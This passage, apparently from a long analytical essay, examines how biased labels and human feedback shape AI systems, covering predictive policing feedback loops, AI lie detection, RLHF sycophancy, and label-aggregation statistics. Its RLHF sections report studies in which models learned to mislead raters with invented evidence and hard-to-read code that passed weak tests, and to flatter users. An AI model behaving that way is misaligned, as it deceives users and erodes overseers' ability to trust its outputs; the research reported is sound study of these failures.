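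Glickman and Sharot then had 50 new people do the task with the network. On each trial, participants answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.72% of the trials on which the network disagreed. Their initial answers on each trial also shifted toward "more sad." They had given that answer 49.9% of the time when working alone, compared with 56.3% when working with the network. With the network, the rate rose from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last.

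In a human-only comparison, people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, calling 54.8% of them more sad, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. Another 50 people then worked with those answers. The share of arrays they called more sad barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.45%, and they switched their answers in only 11.27% of disagreements.

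People followed the network partly because its answers were more biased toward "more sad" than human answers were, and partly because they believed the answers came from a machine. When the researchers presented the network as a human participant, people's rate of "more sad" answers rose to 55.28% by the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%. Both increases were smaller than the increase among people who knew they were working with an AI.

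The experiment is strong evidence that bias passes from people to a network and from the network back to people. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced, so the further escalation they warn of is a prediction. The bias they studied was also a general tendency to favor one answer, whereas an officer's prejudice about accents affects only some travelers.

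A later experiment in the same paper tested a bias closer to a social prejudice. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a White man 32.36% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.20% afterward. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

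### When suspicion decides who gets searched

At a checkpoint, officers' suspicions also determine what evidence is collected. Suppose 5% of travelers carry contraband, and the rate is the same for those with and without a foreign accent. Officers search 300 of 1,000 accented travelers and 100 of 1,000 others, choosing at random within each group. They find contraband on 15 accented travelers and 5 others. If a developer labels every unsearched traveler innocent, accented travelers will seem three times as likely to be smugglers. If the system then directs every search at accented travelers, officers will find no contraband on the others, and no new record will correct the mistake.

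Lum and Isaac (2016) showed in *To predict and serve?* that police records of drug crime can create the same loop. They used data from Oakland, California, where police in 2010 made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere in the city. A national health survey implied that drug use was much more evenly spread. The researchers gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, and recorded where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

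So far the algorithm had mainly reproduced the pattern in the arrests. To simulate the feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Oakland's police did not take part in any of this. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary Lum wrote for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, acknowledges that the comparison with drug use also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live.

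*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model to explain why such a loop can run away. An urn holds balls of two colors, one color for each neighborhood. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where to send the only officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color is added. A neighborhood with more balls therefore gets more visits, which add more balls. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a split that depends on the first few balls and on luck.

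Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive regardless of where officers patrol. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first neighborhood should get 47.6% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it would get 46.4% if the system weighted reported and discovered crimes equally, and 29% if reported crimes had only 5% of the weight. Airports have little comparable data, because nobody reports the lies that officers believe.

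*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed the only randomized trial among these studies. Each day, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police were randomly assigned a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. This counts against the idea that the algorithm immediately made arrests more biased than the analysts did, though both could have been biased. The study provides little evidence about slow feedback, because it did not examine how patrols became concentrated over time.

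Feedback can favor a different group than one might expect. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. On average, the predictive systems were less biased than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, but their bias grew faster. In some simulations, officers increasingly went to White neighborhoods.

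A model trained on the results of police searches can even reverse the officers' prejudice. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) consider police who search some pedestrians because of behavior that the data do not record. Suppose the police search white pedestrians only for very suspicious behavior but search almost every Black pedestrian. Many searches of white pedestrians will then turn up contraband, while most searches of Black pedestrians will turn up nothing, so a model trained only on searched pedestrians will rate Black pedestrians as lower risk.

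The outcome depended on the label in simulations that used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk program and varied how strongly the searches were biased against Black pedestrians.

| What the model learns to predict | Effect of more biased searches |
|---|---|
| Whether police found contraband, using only people they searched | Fewer Black pedestrians rank as high risk |
| Whether police searched the person | More Black pedestrians rank as high risk |
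| Whether police searched and found contraband, counting everyone else as clean | More Black pedestrians rank as high risk |

The reversal occurs only if officers honestly record what they find, and it is still an error because the model misjudges the groups' relative risk. A "deceptive" mark resembles the decision to search, so a model trained on such marks would reproduce the prejudice. At a checkpoint, a developer would do better to train the model on what searches found, and better still to have officers search some travelers at random.

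### What people do with a machine's verdict

Biased outputs can make users more biased, but accurate outputs can improve users' judgment. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.62 points to 2.66. When they worked with an algorithm that was always right, their average error fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

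Advice can also counteract a prejudice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues had 782 people choose character traits to describe strangers' faces, first alone and then with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. Suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated the bias and even reversed it, though participants were less likely to accept them.

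People may reject an AI's accusation of lying even when it is right. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 participants written statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants rated each statement on a 100-point scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. On average, they rated statements the AI called deceptive 19 points closer to the truthful end than the AI had, but rated those it called truthful only 5 points closer to the deceptive end. Their ratings differed more from the AI's when its accusations were more confident.

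Part of that last effect may come from the scale, because a confident verdict lies near one end, far from any moderate answer. But the scale cannot explain why participants resisted accusations so much more than verdicts of "truthful".

Participants' resistance lowered their performance when the AI was good. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. With the weak AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants resisted the accurate AI only somewhat less than the weak one, moving its "lie" verdicts about 17 points toward "truthful", compared with about 22 points for the weak AI. If a lie detector had been trained into rating people with foreign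 accents as liars, the same reluctance would protect some of them.

People who choose to consult a lie-detection algorithm are more likely to act on its accusations than people who are shown them unasked. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 people each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans, knowing that half the statements were lies. Without help, only 19% accused the writer of lying. Some participants could pay a small fee for the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of people who saw that verdict without asking. People who asked for a verdict but did not receive one made accusations about as often as those who never asked, so the buyers were not significantly more accusatory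 by nature. An officer who chooses to consult a lie detector may resemble the buyers, and could then pass its errors into the next set of training labels.

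## What happens when human judgments serve as rewards

Chatbot developers train a model to produce the kind of answer that human judges preferred, so the model learns to display whatever cues swayed them. A faulty lie detector, by contrast, may mislead the officer who consults it, but it only detects cues that travelers already give off and does not change how the next traveler talks.

Suppose a smuggling ring obtained a classifier trained on officers' marks and had its couriers practice until the classifier scored them "truthful". Because officers distrust people who seem incompetent, the couriers would learn to seem competent while still lying about what was in the suitcase. Developers who reward a model for pleasing its judges give it much the same training, usually without intending to.

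### From paired answers to a reward

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to imitate good responses to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as two steps.

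In the first step, a person reads a prompt x and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the person chose y, the reward model's penalty is

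−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. If people choose one response over another with probability q, the average penalty is lowest when the gap between their scores equals log(q/(1 − q)). The formula does not include the reason for the choice, so a rater who chose a response after checking its facts has the same effect on the scores as one who chose it for its tone.

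In the second step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step, in which training ends at

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β r(x, y)).

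The number β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

### Which way training pushes

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sound confident, half sound hesitant, and half of each group is correct. Raters seldom check an answer because doing so takes twenty minutes. Raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally correct, and the correct answer 52% of the time when both sound equally confident.

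A reward model fitted to these choices gives log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41 points, for confidence and log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points, for correctness. A confident incorrect answer therefore scores higher than a hesitant correct one. Each unit increase in β multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 1.5 and the odds of a correct one by about 1.08.

| Training pressure (β) | Confident answers | Correct answers | Answers both confident and wrong |
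|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 29% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% | 30% |

A classifier trained on the same choices would learn the same two numbers, but half the answers it read would still be hesitant, whereas the chatbot almost entirely stops writing hesitant answers.

Accuracy also improves in this example, because raters reward truth a little. If they never checked answers, accuracy would stay at 50% no matter how long training continued, and confident falsehoods would approach half of all answers. Accuracy also improves little on questions the chatbot finds hard. If it gets a question right only 2% of the time, training with β = 5 raises that to about 3%, while the share of confident answers still rises to 88%.

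Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let p be the share of answers with the trait before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among answers with the trait, m₀ the average among answers without it, and Z the average over all answers. Then

change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

For confidence at β = 1, setting m₀ = 1 gives m₁ = 1.5 and Z = 1.25. The change is then 0.25 × 0.5/1.25 = 0.10, which is the rise from 50% to 60% in the table.

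A trait spreads under gentle training when answers that have it score higher on average. But a few exceptional scores can matter more than the average when training is hard. For example, hard training can make flattery more common even if most answers that flatter the user score poorly, provided a handful score extremely well. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes a trait little when almost all or almost none of the original answers have it.

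### What raters reward

The worked example assumes that raters are swayed by confidence and overlook errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence of both. They gave several language models hidden instructions to write in different styles, such as authoritatively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 responses to tasks like summarizing a news article. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, checking claims on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of responses. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves.

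| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

By the researchers' count, assertive responses were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain an error. Crowdworkers found errors in the assertive responses less than a third as often. The cautious responses may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures are also rough, because they cover about 60 responses per style and the people who checked the responses had also designed the study.

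A separate group rated each response for overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. This may be because raters liked assertiveness or because good responses sounded assertive. An earlier part of the study suggests that quality ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Across 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also found more factual errors in a response when the researchers showed it under the wrong request, although this made the text no less accurate. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

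Raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. But raters also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

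The same team tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. The reward model had been trained on both human and AI judgments. The team wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and paired a persuasive sycophantic reply with a truthful one for each. To make the test severe, they selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up showed a similar pattern, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

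Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured how often the chatbot repeated a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. This happened less often when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as reinforcement learning progressed. Praise for work the user said they liked also increased during reinforcement learning. A reward model's preference for agreement therefore does not by itself determine whether sycophancy rises, because the reward model also favors truth and many other qualities.

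### A disputed experiment on misled raters

If training teaches a chatbot to display what raters like, its mistakes should become harder for them to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 paid raters. Some had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, which they could consult. Others had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could write their own tests for it. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

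The question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one built from judgments of the same task and one from general preferences. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests available, since the raters mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
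|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters could not follow, so they had to rely on their own tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the raters wrote but 27% of the full set, while the original model's version passed 58% of the full set.

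Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the experiment may explain much of this. The question-answering model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough to answer the question. The reward models scored the model's arguments without seeing any of the story, so they had nothing to check the arguments against, and training could make the model more persuasive but not more accurate.

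Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, restoring the missing text and replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or another of their changes therefore also mattered. They reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study.

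The original finding that human raters approved more wrong answers after training still stands. But ordinary preference training might not have the same effect, since a developer would normally let the reward model read the document. The flawed version is closer to lie detection than ordinary training is, because the reward model had only the argument to go on, much like someone judging a stranger's account of a suitcase.

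### Where sycophancy comes from

In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became conspicuously sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback has misled people in production systems, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users, not paid annotators. The source of the feedback matters for sycophancy because a user who holds a false belief has more reason to enjoy hearing it confirmed than a stranger paid to compare two answers.

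Preference training may still be a smaller cause than these cases suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. It used three tests: whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, sides with the user's stated opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

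Most of the flattery in personal advice appeared earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when scores on that test rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. But all three models also became less likely to abandon correct answers at that stage. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes of sycophancy in the data they choose for every stage of training.

This is good evidence against blaming sycophancy on preference data alone, but weaker evidence about reward models. The developers of these three models adjusted them directly from paired answers, without a separate reward model. Human judgment can also enter during fine-tuning, when someone decides which responses are good enough to imitate.

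Much of the agreement that raters reward is deserved. Confirming a user's correct calculation, for example, is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Removing every sign of a preference for agreement from the labels would therefore remove some valid judgments too.

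### Errors that do little harm, and rewards that people can check

A reward model can score an answer wrongly without teaching the chatbot anything bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified language model with a single prompt. If a bad answer scores higher than it should but still below the chatbot's average, training generally makes it rarer. If the chatbot would almost never write the answer, its score has little effect on training.

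Some errors even help. If a chatbot often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training on perfectly accurate scores can make the mediocre answer so dominant that the chatbot takes a very long time to find the excellent one. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer as terrible would avoid the delay. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a real language model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier and the model earned half marks for following it, the model sometimes never learned the other. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it both.

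A preference for confident answers is unlikely to be one of the harmless errors. In the worked example, the average answer scores 0.24 before training, a confident wrong answer scores 0.41, and a hesitant right one scores 0.08. Confident wrong answers are common and score above average, so training makes them more frequent. At β = 1, hesitant right answers fall from 25% to about 21% of all answers.

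Reward models are hard to evaluate by counting how often they agree with human choices. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still improve a chatbot slowly if its scores are too close together. A less accurate one whose scores are further apart can improve it faster. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors. It usually predicted a chatbot's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

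For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human preferences with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. A confident tone then does not increase the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

Automatic checks can still miss errors. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests are always incomplete and that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps. The programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters came from a model trained on a weak automatic check of two easy tests. Checkable rewards also may not remove a model's existing habits. In one of Yang and colleagues' three models, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage that included such rewards, a larger increase than preference training caused in any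 of the nine comparisons.

Where no automatic check exists, better raters can help. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about a fifth of ordinary responses, while crowdworkers found them in only 4%. They recommend using trained, well-motivated annotators. Such annotators cost more, but in the worked example, if raters chose the correct answer 70% of the time instead of 52%, correctness would earn 0.85 points, twice as much as confidence.

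### How far the comparison with lie judgments holds

People judging chatbots and people judging liars both fall back on manner because they cannot easily check the facts. Before the chatbot was trained, Wen and colleagues' raters were right about 57–59% of its answers to questions about the story, not far above the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for lies. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they were right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Few liars in laboratory studies have had comparable practice, so the 54% figure may overstate how well people would do against speakers who had rehearsed against a model of their judges.

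The comparison is weakest on remedies. A rater with more time, better tools or relevant expertise can find out whether a chatbot's claim is true. An observer of a stranger's brief statement often has nothing to look up, and even professionals judge it no better than laypeople. Paying for experts can improve a reward based on facts but would do little to improve one based on unaided impressions of honesty. A developer would have to pay for evidence instead, such as a search of the suitcase.

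People also prefer answers that are relevant, complete and readable, and their preference labels are usually reasonable evidence of those qualities. A developer can therefore gain a great deal from preference training even when the labels provide little information about accuracy. "Deceptive" marks are meant only to identify lying, so they have no comparable value if they fail to do so.

If a chatbot earned rewards for seeming honest, adopting a credible manner would be the easiest way to raise its score, because judges respond much more to a credible manner than to lying itself. The chatbot would resemble Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, except that it would also write the evidence that people judge.

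### Language models as judges of lies

A developer who finds human judges too slow or too expensive can use a language model instead. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 written statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 verdicts, the models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements truthful. Both figures are close to those for Bond and DePaulo's human judges.

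The study mainly tested whether theories of deception would help the models. Each prompt summarized the core principles of one of seven theories. In half the runs, a search program also supplied six relevant passages from that theory's main publications. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, so the passages did not help. Because every prompt included a summary, this comparison doesn't show how the models would have done with no theory at all.

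The choice of theory affected the models' bias much more than their accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%. The models were most accurate when prompted with the theory that honest accounts contain more details and complications, which fits most experts' view that detail is a valid cue. They called 88.1% of statements truthful when prompted with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and believe one another. They called only 32.2% truthful when prompted with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check. A developer using these models as annotators could raise the share of "deceptive" labels from 12% to 68% by changing the theory in the prompt, without making the labels much better evidence of lying.

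The models did much worse than chance on some material. When prompts drew on a theory that deception develops in the exchange between two people, only 32.4% of the models' verdicts on one set of interviews about cheating were right, and 28.8% with the extra passages. Errors that consistent mean the models were interpreting some cue backwards, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn to classify cheaters as honest.

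Earlier studies that Markowitz and Levine review also found biases that varied with the model and the material. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost every statement truthful, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion or gave the actual proportion of lies. Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to judge opinions about friends as truthful and videos of interviews about cheating as lies. Telling it to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. Another study reported nearly 80% accuracy on courtroom testimony but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The courtroom result calls for caution because the labels come from verdicts and some of the trials may have been covered in the model's training data.

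These results don't settle whether language models share the folk belief that liars look away, because the 700 statements were text and contained no information about gaze. The theory closest to that belief, which says that a liar's emotions leak out through facial expressions and behavior, was among the less accurate ones, but a transcript contains few of the cues it relies on.

Using such a model to assign rewards would add the problems of preference training to those of lie detection. A judge that calls almost everything truthful would give almost every answer the same reward, and Razin and colleagues' result implies that a chatbot would learn very slowly from it. A more suspicious judge would give more varied rewards, but based on the cues in its prompt. If the judge followed the verifiability approach, a chatbot could earn a higher score by adding names, times and places that sound easy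 to check, whether or not they were true.

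## Testing labels without knowing the truth

Developers often receive labels from officers or language models with no record of who was lying. They can still easily calculate how often the annotators agreed and how well a model trained on some of the labels predicts the rest, which is called held-out accuracy. Both figures can be high even when the labels are no better than chance at identifying who was lying.

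Suppose three officers watch the same clips from the imaginary checkpoint. Half the travelers have a foreign accent, half are lying, and the two are unrelated. Working alone, each officer labels 80% of the travelers with an accent "deceptive" and 20% of those without one. Each officer therefore labels 50% of travelers correctly, the same rate as flipping a coin.

Any two of these officers agree on 68% of clips, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their kappa is 0.36, well above the 0.135 for LieCatcher's players. A model that learns to judge by accent will match 80% of an officer's marks on new clips. Testing it on held-out marks cannot reveal the mistake, because the same officers made those marks with the same habit.

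A developer can learn more from low figures than from high ones. The square-root rule means that labels with low reliability cannot correlate strongly with lying. Low held-out accuracy is harder to interpret, because the officers may have noticed something the model's inputs leave out.

### Inferring the truth from several annotators

Statisticians have a well-known method for estimating each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows who is right. The method assumes that every case has one true answer and that every annotator has fixed error rates. For an officer judging travelers, these are the rate of accusing truthful travelers and the rate of believing liars.

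The calculation usually starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle. In one step, it compares each annotator's labels with the current guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates. In the other, it uses those rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the revision as a formula, which in slightly different notation is

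P(true answer to case i is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(z_i1, k) × θ_2(z_i2, k) × … × θ_M(z_iM, k).

Here π_k is the share of cases whose true answer is k, z_im is annotator m's label for case i, and θ_m(j, k) is the chance that annotator m answers j when the true answer is k.

Weighting annotators by their accuracy can work much better than a majority vote. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Five annotators who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each, or 2.03 together, so the first annotator outvotes all five.

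Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if the annotators' errors are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's response gives no information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the model. The three officers' errors are not independent. Each officer marks half of the liars "deceptive", so if their errors were independent, two of them would both accuse 25% of liars. They both accuse 34%, because the same accents sway them.

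The method attributes this extra agreement to accuracy. If errors were independent, two annotators who were each right with probability p would agree on a share p² + (1 − p)² of cases. That share is 0.68 when p is 0.8. (It is also 0.68 when p is 0.2, so the method has to assume that annotators do better than chance.) The method therefore rates each officer 80% accurate when each is at 50%. When all three mark a traveler "deceptive", it puts the probability of a lie at

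0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%,

although half of such travelers are telling the truth.

No other calculation on the same marks could avoid this. A second airport could have the same officers and the same mix of accents, but with everyone with a foreign accent lying and nobody else. The officers there would actually be 80% accurate, but their marks would form exactly the same patterns as at the first airport, so a developer who had only the marks could not tell which airport they came from.

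Adding officers with the same habit makes matters worse, because their combined votes identify each traveler's accent with more certainty, and the method reports that certainty as confidence about lying. With only three officers, the developer cannot check how well the model fits. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, which gives seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven numbers to estimate: the share of liars and two error rates per officer. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives the estimates for this three-test case and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

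Statisticians have tried adding terms for the dependence between annotators. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the extra terms can leave too little information for a unique estimate. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, used six language models as judges, and their method beat the classical ones on three real tasks. They also prove that when judges' votes are dependent, a method that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges it has, even if every judge is better than chance. But modeling the dependence between officers would not help at the two airports, because it would not tell the developer whether the officers are all responding to lying or to something else.

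### How far off the estimates are

Researchers can measure the resulting error in fields where a trustworthy answer exists. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects several comparisons for the family of models that includes Dawid and Skene's. In one, from Pepe and Janes, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment and also had a reference diagnosis.

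| Hearing test | False alarms, model's estimate | False alarms, against the diagnosis | Missed cases, model's estimate | Missed cases, against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

The model made every test look much better than it was. In another comparison, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. For the question that asked about a D or an F, the model estimated that 2% of those who had received one failed to report it. University records showed that the figure was 26%. Presumably many of the same people forgot or hid their bad grades each time, and the model treated their consistent answers as correct.

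Spencer explains the pattern with a result from 1988. Under common conditions, fitting such a model in effect selects the hidden categories that make the annotators' errors look smallest, so the real errors are at least as large as the estimates. But when the annotators also respond to some other characteristic of the case, the estimates can be too high.

Spencer applied the same approach to jury verdicts, which supply the labels in the Real-life Trial dataset. The data covered 271 American trials and included the jury's verdict, the verdict the judge would have given, and ratings of the evidence from both. Spencer's model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have been acquitted. Spencer treats this as an optimistic estimate of the jury's error rate, though the trials were not a random sample.

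Language models have the same weakness when they serve as annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and a similar weighting scheme recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli's standard was itself a human majority, so any mistake that most of the 100 people made counted as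 the truth.

The method's confidence also doesn't show whether its labels are wrong. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the method was more than 99% confident in its answer for 92% of the items in one collection of safety ratings and 98% in another. A newer method, *AGORA* (2026), weights AI judges by their estimated reliability. It performed better than standard alternatives on three benchmarks, but its authors warn that its results inherit any bias that all the judges share.

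### Labels that a model doubts

A developer with only one label per clip cannot compare annotators, but can look for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a widely applicable procedure for doing this. The developer trains the model in rounds, so that each clip's predicted probabilities come from a version that never saw that clip's label. The threshold for each category is the average probability the model gives that category among clips that already carry its label. If a clip labeled "truthful" has a probability of "deceptive" above the "deceptive" threshold, the procedure flags its label as a likely mistake.

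This works well when most labels are right and the mistakes are scattered. Northcutt and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile". They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true category but not on the particular case. This assumption is reasonable for leopards, which people mistake for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. It fails for the three officers because they falsely accuse 80% of truthful travelers with an accent and 20% of those without one.

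A model trained on one officer's marks would give accented travelers a 0.8 probability of "deceptive" and other travelers 0.2. Among the clips marked "deceptive", 80% show someone with an accent, so the threshold is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

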